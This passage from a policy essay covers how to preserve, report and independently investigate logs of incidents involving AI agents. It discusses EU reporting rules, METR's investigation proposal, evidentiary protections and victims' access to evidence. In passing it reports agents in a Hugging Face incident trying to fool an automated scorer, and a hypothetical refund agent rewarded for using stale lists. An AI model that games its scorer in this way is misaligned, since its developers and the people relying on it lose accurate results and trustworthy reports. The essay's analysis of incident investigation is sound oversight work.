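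Article 73 also restricts retraining. A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. A pipeline that released a new checkpoint every five hours could easily break this rule by accident. Keeping an exact copy of the old version would probably be the simplest precaution, and it would let engineers fix the fault sooner.

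Reporting laws reduce the benefit of staying silent, but their definitions leave out many failures. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, so SB 53 might have required a report only under its clause on models that deceive their developer. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than their developer, or that the behavior didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. Wider definitions would cover more failures, but officials would have many more reports to read.

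As of September 2026, the United States had no federal equivalent to the EU's reporting requirement, under which OpenAI had already reported one incident, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. DW describes a federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records. The preservation requirement could matter more to victims, who may never see a report to the government.

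### Independent investigators

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on July 28, 2026, the day before OpenAI agreed to the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

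The investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived anyone. They would then look for the cause in training, and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. For this they would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior;
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident;
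- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers to find out how often similar incidents had occurred.

A more thorough investigation could include an *ablation*, in which researchers retrain the model without part of its training data and study how its behavior changes. Suppose the refund agent had earned rewards in 500 earlier runs that used old lists. If a version trained without those runs checked the date of each list, the rewards were probably part of the cause. This would be strong evidence for engineers and courts, but only a company that had kept the 500 runs could provide it.

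METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was closer to the narrow kind. In *METR DFIR Role*, the security writer Ottenheimer (2026) disputes its independence, citing OpenAI's control over the data and the redactions. He also notes that the investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

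Ottenheimer's criticism is harsh, but most of it concerns terms that METR itself disclosed. A company that can refuse access can also set conditions, and the companies with the worst records have the most reason to refuse. He also points to security failures at METR, including a stolen access key. METR says it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Even so, each outside investigator who receives raw logs adds another way for them to leak.

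The terms for outside reviews of AI companies can improve without a law. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact it, though Anthropic made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. These were risk assessments, but an accident investigator could use the same terms.

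Two writers quoted in Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, propose a federal body modeled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Companies would no longer control access, but the public expense would be considerable. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyze AI incidents, and that secret investigations may not lead to public accountability. They suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends.

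### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Training | Victims' access to evidence | Privacy | Candor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer retention for risky agents | Engineers can return to old failures | Much better if someone enforces it | Worse, because more records exist for longer | Companies may avoid calling an agent risky |
| Sealed copy with a hash chain | Engineers can freely clean their own copy | Better, because later changes and gaps become visible | Worse if the sealed store leaks | Little effect on what people write |
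| Aviation-style protection | More explanations and near misses to learn from | The log remains available, but the official conclusion doesn't reach the jury | Good if someone removes the names | Probably better, though the evidence is mixed |
| Compulsory incident reports | Early warnings with little detail; Article 73 may delay a fix | Limited, because reports go to the government | Little added risk if reports stay short | Mixed, because early reports may be vague |
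| Independent investigators | Can trace a failure to its cause in training | Good only if they publish or a court can obtain their work | Outsiders see raw logs | Better if the company can't control the conclusions |

A victim who needs the log benefits most from retention and sealing rules, while an engineer who needs to explain it benefits most from aviation-style protection. These rules conflict very little, since a legislature could require companies to keep the log and still restrict the use of the engineer's explanation.

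### The case against new protections

Any protection for explanations may shield companies from the people they harmed. Victims would still get the facts, as supporters can point out, but facts may be of little use without analysis, which can cost far more than one customer's loss. The customer's lawyer would have good reason to want the analysis the company had already done.

Protection could also weaken deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cause 100 accidents a year and 60 of the victims win compensation. If a new protection reduced the success rate to 40%, the number of victims without compensation would rise from 40 to 60. To bring that number back to 40, better learning would have to prevent a third of the accidents. The comparisons of doctors under different laws give little reason to expect such a large improvement.

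Victims lose less from protection if the protected analysis wouldn't otherwise exist. One lawyer estimated that written breach reports fell from 75% of cases to 25%. If protection reversed that fall, then out of every 100 cases, engineers would have 50 more reports to learn from, but victims would lose access to 25 they could have obtained. If companies would have written all 75 anyway, protection would keep them from victims without producing any new ones. Nobody has good figures for AI companies, so a legislature that adopted such a protection should probably set an expiry date and require a study before renewing it.

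A company shouldn't be able to make a log secret by attaching it to a protected report, and American law already prevents hospitals from doing this with patients' charts. The law could let judges release an analysis when a victim couldn't get a fair trial without it, as they can with cockpit recordings. It could also keep a report from the jury but leave it open to discovery, so that the victim's expert could read it and repeat the work more cheaply. Of these options, the last would help victims most, though engineers would find it the least reassuring.

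Lawmakers could also offer protection only to companies that hand over the complete log. This would reward companies for keeping evidence, but probably not enough on its own. In the earlier example, where uncertainty about intent reduced the expected penalty for a missing log to $240,000, the protection would have to be worth more than $720,000 in each lawsuit to persuade a company to keep its most damaging logs. Keeping one memo from a jury is seldom worth that much, so lawmakers would also need to require companies to retain logs and use audits to catch those that delete them anyway.
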